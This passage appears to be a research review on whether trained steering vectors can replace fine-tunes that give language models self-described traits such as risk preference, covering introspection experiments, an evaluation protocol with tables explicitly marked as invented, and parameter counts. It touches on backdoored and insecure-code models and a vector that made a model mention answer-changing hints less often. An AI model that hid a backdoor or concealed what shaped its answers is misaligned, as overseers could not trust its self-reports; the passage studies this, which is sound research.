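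The interim report also used different self-description questions, such as "what is your risk predisposition from 1 to 10", and its main score compared the logits of risky and safe answers. These questions are much more vulnerable to word association than a personality questionnaire that never mentions risk. If the trained vector had little effect on the Big Five Inventory, that would mean either that it promotes risk-related words or that a taste for risk has little to do with being talkative.

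A preference for smaller amounts could also be involved. Wang and colleagues list the ten tokens closest to a vector they extracted from the safe adapter. Six of them mean "less", "lowering" or "reduction" in various languages, and only two are about caution. In the gambles, the risky option typically offers the largest possible payoff, so this preference could lead to safe choices. It could also lower a self-rating on a scale from 1 to 10. It explains a choice between the words "risky" and "safe" less naturally, and nobody has tested this explanation on the trained vector.

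The vectors also act in different places. Wang and colleagues applied theirs at one layer and the last token of a 12B model, while Kocielnik and colleagues applied theirs at several layers and every token of smaller models. The experiments don't show how much this matters.

Another study suggests that vectors based on choices can have wider effects. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the gamble it picked and replaced the other with a random one. They estimated the model's preference for each gamble from these choices, then used regression to find a direction in its activations that predicted those estimates.

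Vectors built this way changed the model's choices on four new gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. A vector built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on choices. Making the model more likely to use words about risk is evidently not enough to change its behavior, at least in this model, so changes in both choices and self-description would be hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

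The choice-based vectors also changed the model's risk ratings for real-world events such as cheating on an exam. But these ratings are about the world, so they resemble a control question more than a self-description. The main method worked best at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, and each layer had its own vector, so the result doesn't show that one vector changes both equally well.

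Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link between behavior and self-description that is weak in the original model. This could explain why Betley's fine-tuned models described themselves accurately. It can't explain a trained vector's success, because the model's weights stay frozen and the vector can only use links that already exist. If the vector really changes both behavior and self-description, the original model must have a direction that affects both, and none of the nine extraction methods found it. Alternatively, word association or answer format may have inflated the self-description scores.

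The link between choices and self-description seems to vary between models and vectors. In Ministral, one own-choice vector from the card game also shifted DOSPERT scores toward risk by 15 control standard deviations, while the other shifted them by only 0.1. In Llama, the first method's vector shifted scores toward caution by 4.3 control standard deviations. Since two vectors based on similar choices can affect self-description very differently, a failure with one extracted vector is weak evidence about what gradient descent could find.

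### Steering a model's readiness to report

A trained vector can also change how readily a model reports on itself. The clearest case is a vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which raised Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false reports. The researchers trained it at layer 29 of 62 on 8,000 examples. Half contained an injected concept, which the model was trained to confirm and name briefly, and the rest had no injected concept and were paired with a short denial.

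The model had at least part of this ability before the vector was trained. When the researchers removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, without training it on reports, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers think assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and this habit hides some of what the models can detect. The trained vector seems to counteract the habit. It contains a component that promotes "yes", and it suppresses the internal feature that contributes most to the default answer of "no".

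The model still answered "no" when there was nothing to detect, so a simple push toward "yes" can't account for the result. The researchers also tested this explanation for the model's ordinary detection ability. They took pairs of detectable concepts and subtracted one vector from the other, in both orders. The two resulting vectors point in opposite directions, so if detection depended on a push along a single line, the model should detect at most one of them. It detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

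The vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. When the researchers inserted passages into the model's answers, the model recognized 36.3% of them as not its own without the vector and 16.1% with it. The vector also reduced how often the model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer to a test question, from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The model's answers in these tests were about half as long with the vector. The researchers attribute this to training on short, confident statements.

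Readiness to report probably doesn't explain the risk results, because it would not make one vector produce risky answers and another produce safe ones. It is a more serious concern for questions where any admission counts as a success, such as whether a model has a backdoor or writes insecure code, because a vector that only made the model stop denying things would score well on them.

### A protocol for judging a substitute

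A convincing test of a vector that is supposed to replace a fine-tune should include the following steps.

1. Score the original model, the fine-tune and the steered model on every test.
2. Repeat every test with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and token positions. Do this at each strength, because random vectors become more disruptive as they get longer. Kocielnik and colleagues found that random vectors shifted the questionnaires five to nine times as much at strength 8 as at strength 1.
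3. Ask the same questions about other people and about the topic in general, and ask the model to rate itself on an unrelated trait.
4. Reverse every scale and swap the order of the options.
5. Collect free-form answers, and score coherence separately from content. Lederman and Mahowald first check whether an answer is coherent, then whether it claims to detect anything, and only then whether it names the right concept.
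6. Measure behavior on tasks that differ from the training examples.
7. Plot behavior and self-description against strength, together with coherence.

Free-form answers matter because a score based on a few answer tokens can ignore most of what the model would write. In Kocielnik's balloon game, the valid answers had only about 4% of the model's probability. But free-form answers can't replace a test of behavior. When Sun and Zhang steered a model toward forgiveness, a judge rated its answers as more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them. In a game about trusting a player who had betrayed it, the model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent only a small amount of money.

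Reversed scales make it possible to estimate a bias toward high numbers. Let $x$ be the model's self-rating when 100 means risk-seeking, and $y$ its rating when 100 means risk-averse. If the bias is the same on both scales, then

$$t = \frac{x-y}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{x+y}{2} - 50$$

where $t$ is the model's lean toward risk and $b$ is its bias toward high numbers.

The scores below are invented to show how the protocol works. The last column gives the average for eight random vectors, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

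| Invented scores | Original | Fine-tune | Vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices on new gambles (%) | 45 | 95 | 93 | 46 (3) |
| Risky choices in a different game (%) | 40 | 70 | 58 | 41 (3) |
| Self-rating, 100 = risk-seeking | 40 | 80 | 84 | 42 (4) |
| Self-rating, 100 = risk-averse | 60 | 24 | 40 | 61 (4) |
| Rating of a typical accountant, 100 = risk-seeking | 25 | 29 | 41 | 27 (4) |
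| Self-rating for tidiness, 100 = very tidy | 60 | 62 | 72 | 61 (4) |
| Free-form answers that describe a risk-taker (%) | 10 | 70 | 40 | 11 (4) |

On the ordinary self-rating, the vector appears to beat the fine-tune, recovering 110% of its effect. The reversed scale shows that this is misleading. The original model has a lean of −10 and no bias, the fine-tune has a lean of 28 and a bias of 2, and the steered model has a lean of 22 and a bias of 12. Using the lean alone, the vector recovers

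$$R = \frac{22-(-10)}{28-(-10)} = \frac{32}{38} \approx 84\%$$

The tidiness rating supports this correction, since it also rises by 12 under the vector. The accountant's rating rises by 16, so about 4 points remain after subtracting the bias. These may come from word association, or from the model using its own attitude to judge other people. If these 4 points and the 2 that remain for the fine-tune are all word association, the vector's recovery falls to 28/36, or about 78%, which is still a large effect on self-description.

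The vector recovers 96% of the fine-tune's effect on gambles like the training examples, but only 60% in a different game and 50% in free-form answers. Although its effect in the different game is 5.7 standard deviations above the random average, the vector couldn't replace the fine-tune for a researcher who needed all of its effects.

A stronger vector might close the gap, so the last step is to vary the strength. These scores are also invented, with strength 1 matching the table above:

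| Strength | Risky choices on new gambles (%) | Lean toward risk, $t$ | Coherent free-form answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −10 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 5 | 99 |
| 1 | 93 | 22 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 96 | 27 | 78 |
| 2 | 94 | 12 | 46 |

At strength 0.5, the vector recovers 52% of the fine-tune's effect on choices and 39% of its effect on self-description. This would fit a suggestion by Levy, a commenter on the interim report, that a vector may carry less of a model's awareness of a trait than of the trait itself. Both effects rise together up to strength 1, but the sum of two unrelated vectors would give the same curves, so the curves aren't evidence of a shared cause. At strength 1.5, the lean toward risk nearly matches the fine-tune's, but more than a fifth of the free-form answers are incoherent. Reporting only the self-ratings at that strength would make the vector look like an almost complete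 substitute for the fine-tune.

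## Counting the parameters a self-described trait needs

A vector that passed all these tests could replace an adapter with thousands of times as many parameters. The exact ratio depends on the model's dimensions and on how many matrices the adapter changes.

### The count for each model

In Gemma 3 12B, the residual stream has 3,840 dimensions, and each MLP block expands it to 15,360 intermediate values. A vector at the output of an MLP block therefore has 3,840 trained numbers. A rank-1 adapter on one down-projection has a column of 3,840 numbers and a row of 15,360:

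$$3{,}840 + 15{,}360 = 19{,}200$$

Wang and colleagues used rank 64, so their single-layer adapter had 64 times as many, or 1,228,800. Their all-layer adapter changed three matrices in every MLP block: the down-projection and the two matrices that do the expanding. All three have the same pair of dimensions, so the total over 48 layers is

$$64 \times 3 \times 48 \times 19{,}200 = 176{,}947{,}200$$

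This is 46,080 times the length of the vector. The whole language model has about 11.8 billion parameters by Google DeepMind's count, including the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). That is roughly three million parameters for each number in the trained vector.

Bozoukov and colleagues used three other models. Their all-layer adapter also covered the attention matrices, but the last column below counts only its parameters for the MLP matrices, at rank 32, so the figures are minimums. If the rank was 64, as their appendix states, the minimums double.

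| Model | Trait | Vector | Rank-1 adapter | All-layer adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Risk | 3,584 | 3,584 + 14,336 = 17,920 | Over 72 million |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Insecure code | 5,120 | 5,120 + 27,648 = 32,768 | Over 201 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | Word game | 4,608 | 4,608 + 36,864 = 41,472 | Over 183 million |

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, and *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists the layer counts of both Gemma 2 models. The other figures come from the models' public configuration files.

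Most of a rank-1 adapter's parameters (80% in Gemma 3) are in its row, which determines how much the adapter adds for each input. Bozoukov's trained vectors have no row and still scored at least as well as the rank-1 adapters on self-description, so those scores didn't depend on varying that amount by input.

### Why the vector's length is an upper bound

The model's width sets how many numbers a vector has, regardless of how many the trait needs. At 16 bits each, the 3,840 numbers take up 61,440 bits. The training data for risk had about 230 questions with one-letter answers. Given the questions, those answers contain at most 230 bits, so they can determine less than 0.4% of what the vector could hold. The rest comes from the questions, the frozen weights, the random start and the order of training.

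Even 230 bits may be far more than needed. If the model already distinguishes risky options from safe ones, a single bit determines all the answers: the choice between "pick the risky one" and "pick the safe one".

The experiment's tests don't determine all 3,840 numbers either. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit difference on question $i$, a vector that isn't too strong changes that difference by about

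$$\Delta_i \approx g_i \cdot v$$

Suppose a second vector had to match the first one's effect exactly on the 230 training questions, the 58 validation questions and the ten questions about self-description. In a linear approximation, that gives 298 equations in 3,840 unknowns, so the second vector can differ from the first in at least 3,542 independent directions. It would then take at most 298 numbers, each multiplying a fixed direction, to reproduce every result. Fewer would probably be enough, since the right answer only has to score higher than the others and the questions have a lot in common. But the approximation misses some effects of a strong vector.

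Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar argument about the model's whole output. With $J$ as the matrix of derivatives of the logits, they point out that if $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, to a first approximation, and infinitely many vectors are interchangeable. The weak point is whether such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than the vector has dimensions, so nothing guarantees a direction with exactly zero effect. The same $v_0$ would also have to work for every prompt.

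Directions with a small effect are easier to find. Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness and added random perpendicular vectors of length 1, trying 50 for each trait. The average change in the trait's score ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 standard deviations. This supports a loose requirement, but the test is demanding only if the steering vector isn't much longer than the vector added to it.

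Training the same vector repeatedly gives more direct evidence. The five vectors that Wang and colleagues trained on one numerical function had low cosine similarity with each other. Part of the difference could be left over from the random starts, which had length 1. If training added the same vector $s$ to each start, the cosine between two runs would be about

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + 1}$$

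This is 0.2 when $s$ has length 0.5 and 0.9 when it has length 3. So unless training moved the vectors only a short distance, the runs must have found different solutions. Wang and colleagues report this comparison for a function but not for risk. For risk, the nearest evidence is the cosine of about 0.5 between a trained and an extracted vector.

### Choices that the count leaves out

The researchers also choose where the vector goes and, for extracted vectors, how strong it is. Picking one of Gemma 3's 48 layers adds

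$$\log_2 48 \approx 5.6 \text{ bits}$$

For Bozoukov's models, the same choice adds 5.4 to 6 bits. Choosing between two places within the layer, three rules for token positions and ten strengths would add another 5.9 bits. The total of about 11.5 bits is negligible next to 61,440 bits, but it would matter for an adapter with a single 16-bit number, because the choices made by hand would hold nearly three-quarters as much information as the trained parameter.

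### Math skills from biases and from 13 numbers

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have cut the number of trained parameters much further, mostly using reinforcement learning on solutions the model writes itself.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one vector per layer, which is added to the layer's output as a bias. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the method trains 131,072 numbers in total. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the score of the version trained as an assistant rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as when all the weights were trained. The base version's score rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% for full training.

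The base model's improvement is probably smaller than it looks. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, so a base model that scores 1% may be failing at the format more than the math. The vectors recovered the whole effect in the assistant version, which is the better test.

The researchers conclude that the vectors amplify skills the model already had. But they start from the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. Under that assumption, any success counts as evidence of an existing skill, so the results can't test the assumption.

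Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got far below the length of one vector with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix $W$ like this:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ itself and describe the few directions in which it has the largest effect. The small matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the $n$ numbers $z_i$, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) in the whole model, Qwen2.5 7B reached 91% on GSM8K under reinforcement learning. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

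It is less clear how much the 13 numbers improved the model, because the paper gives conflicting baselines. The main text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but a table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. If 88.2% is correct, the gain is only about three points, and supervised training made the model worse. The average score across six math benchmarks is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full training, so 13 numbers achieved 66% of full training's gain and 196 achieved 87%.

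These 13 numbers change the model in a different way from a steering vector. TinyLoRA divides this model's 196 attention and MLP matrices into 13 groups, and one number per group controls a fixed pattern of changes to about 15 matrices. The effect of those changes depends on the input. A steering vector has many more numbers, but it acts in one place and adds the same thing every time. Parameter counts measure how much training had to specify, which can be very little even when the change to the model is widespread.

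Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than supervised training because its signal is simpler. If the model writes four solutions to a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks contain at most four bits. A written solution contains far more information, most of it irrelevant wording, and supervised training cannot separate the parts that matter from the rest.

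If this explanation is right, supervised training should be less of a handicap for gambles than for math, because a one-letter answer has no irrelevant wording. Every training answer for insecure code is a whole program, so a supervised adapter much smaller than a vector would be more likely to work for gambles than for code.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. Because it has so few numbers to set, they could train it without gradients. They try a setting, count how many problems the model solves, and use the results so far to choose the next setting. With four or fewer trained numbers, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning overall with about 30% of the computation, so tiny adapters don't depend on one training method.

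Both TinyLoRA studies cover only math. In their self-description experiments, Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues trained nothing smaller than a full vector. Their results therefore show that a self-described trait needs at most 3,584 to 5,120 parameters, depending on the model, but not how much lower the requirement is.

### Selecting a concept the model already has

The leading explanation for these small parameter counts is that training selects something the model already represents. Wang's fuzzy hypothesis applies this idea to traits. Morris and colleagues apply it to math, proposing that the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style of the answers has to change. They suggest that a few parameters may be enough to make the model write longer solutions, which is known to improve accuracy.

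If a vector only selects concepts, as the hypothesis holds, it should fail when the model has no suitable concept. Researchers could test this with gambles in which the correct option is always the one with an odd number of letters. A large adapter might still memorize the training answers, but a single vector would have no existing distinction to use.

Larger models should also need fewer trained numbers, because they represent more concepts in a usable form. Morris and colleagues found this within the Qwen2.5 family, where larger models reached 95% of their best performance with smaller updates. Llama models, however, barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, while a Qwen model gained about five points from one. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, which would make selection easier regardless of how well the model represents concepts.

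It also follows that one vector can replace a dataset only if all the examples require the same concept. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this with results from 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The researchers ran random web text through each fine-tuned model and its original, then averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. The averages revealed what the model had been trained on, even though the text was unrelated to the training data.

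One Qwen model learned to prefer cats from training data made up entirely of number sequences. When the researchers translated the model's average difference into tokens, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". These associations can't have come from the wording of the examples, so they must have been in the model already.

The same paper traces the constant difference to a concept shared by all the training examples and treats it as a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the difference, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well. This limits how far the small parameter counts generalize. Each trait dataset consists entirely of gambles or entirely of insecure programs, so nothing discourages a constant shift. A model fine-tuned on mixed data would have to behave normally on the unrelated examples, and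 a single constant vector might be a much poorer substitute for that fine-tune.

### Functions and cities behind codenames

Wang and colleagues tested two tasks where a model has to learn what a name stands for. In the function task, a random six-letter string stands for a function such as $3x + 2$. The model learns to predict outputs from inputs, then has to describe the function in words and code. In the city task, a name like "City 12345" stands for a real city. The model trains on distances and compass directions to other cities, then has to name the hidden city and answer questions about it.

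A trained vector worked on both tasks, but the researchers added it only at the tokens of the codename. The vector can therefore represent Tokyo without encoding that City 12345 is Tokyo. The researchers supplied that link themselves when they chose where to add the vector, whereas a fine-tune has to learn it from the examples. With two codenames for two cities, a vector added at every token would have to make the model treat the names differently, which is much harder than pushing it toward one concept.

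The all-layer adapter got almost nothing right when asked to describe the function or identify the city, while single-layer adapters and vectors succeeded at some layers. One vector can therefore provide the concept, but there was no successful all-layer fine-tune for it to replace.

These tasks also complicate the idea that training finds the model's existing direction for a concept. For a codename, the obvious candidate for that direction is the activations for the real name, such as "London", minus those for "City 12345". Adding this difference at the codename works well in early layers. But the trained vectors for functions had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding differences, no higher than with the differences for other functions.

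Many different vectors must therefore produce the same function in the model. This is less surprising at an early layer, where the function vector worked best. "Triple it and add two", "3x + 2" and a line of Python code are very different inputs, and later layers must map all of them to the same calculation. Training may find another input that they map to it. It is still reasonable to describe this as selecting a concept, provided that doesn't mean finding the one direction that represents it.

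### What a constant vector can't express

A vector may match a fine-tune on a set of tests without computing the same thing. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare weight changes with steering mathematically. For small changes, fine-tuning an MLP block can do everything that steering its input can, plus one more thing:

$$\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,u$$

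where $u$ stands for the block's intermediate values. Steering at the block's output can make up for this term. A constant vector does so exactly only if the term is the same for every input. That was roughly the case for the gambles, judging by the adapter's difference vectors, and clearly wasn't for the single-layer insecure-code adapters.

Adila and colleagues also prove that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. Their steering is more flexible than a constant vector because the amount it adds depends on the current activation. In their example, the input is a number $x$, and the MLP block computes $F(x) = \max(x, 0)$. The layer outputs $x + F(x)$ in one coordinate and 0 in a second. The table shows what each method can put in the second coordinate, and includes a constant vector for comparison.

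| Method | At $x = 1$ | At $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the block's output weights | $\alpha$ | $0$ |
| Steering that depends on the activation | $2\beta$ | $-\beta$ |
| Constant vector | $c$ | $c$ |

Whatever values training gives $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$, no row can match another unless all three are zero. Fine-tuning can reweight only $F(x)$, which is 0 for negative inputs. Steering after the layer acts on the sum $x + F(x)$, so it can't change $x$ and $F(x)$ separately. The constant vector is the same for every input.

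The proof concerns a single layer with a fixed $F$, so it doesn't rule out a vector matching a fine-tune's scores in a real model, where many later layers process the result. It does imply that matching scores are evidence only about the prompts tested. A fine-tune and a vector that agree on 58 gambles and ten questions about risk could still disagree on untested prompts.

Adila and colleagues came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% of the parameters. In a model the size of Gemma 3 12B, 0.04% would be about 4.7 million parameters, as many as in more than 1,200 steering vectors. Their result is encouraging for steering in general but is weak evidence of what one constant vector can do.

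### Selecting a trait, storing it and knowing about it

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that inducing self-awareness is "remarkably easy". Their parameter counts do support the claim that a few thousand numbers are enough to select a trait. They trained only those numbers, and the model's answers changed to fit the trait.

The trait depends on the model's frozen weights as well as the 3,840 numbers in the risk vector. The weights, not the vector, contain the knowledge that a 50% chance of $100 is riskier than a guaranteed $50, and that someone who prefers the gamble might be called bold. The same vector would presumably do nothing useful if added to an unrelated model of the same width. A full count of the parameters the trait needs would include whichever of the 11.8 billion frozen parameters represent risk, and no experiment with a steering vector measures how many that is.

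The claim that a few parameters suffice for self-knowledge is even stronger, because it requires the model's description to depend on the trait itself. Word association could produce the same answers with the same number of parameters. Even a description that did depend on the trait would rely on mechanisms in the frozen weights, which aren't included in the parameter count.

The backdoor experiment shows that parameter count matters little for self-description. The backdoor vector also has 3,840 parameters, but it didn't make the model report its backdoor, and neither did the all-layer adapter, which has tens of thousands of times as many.
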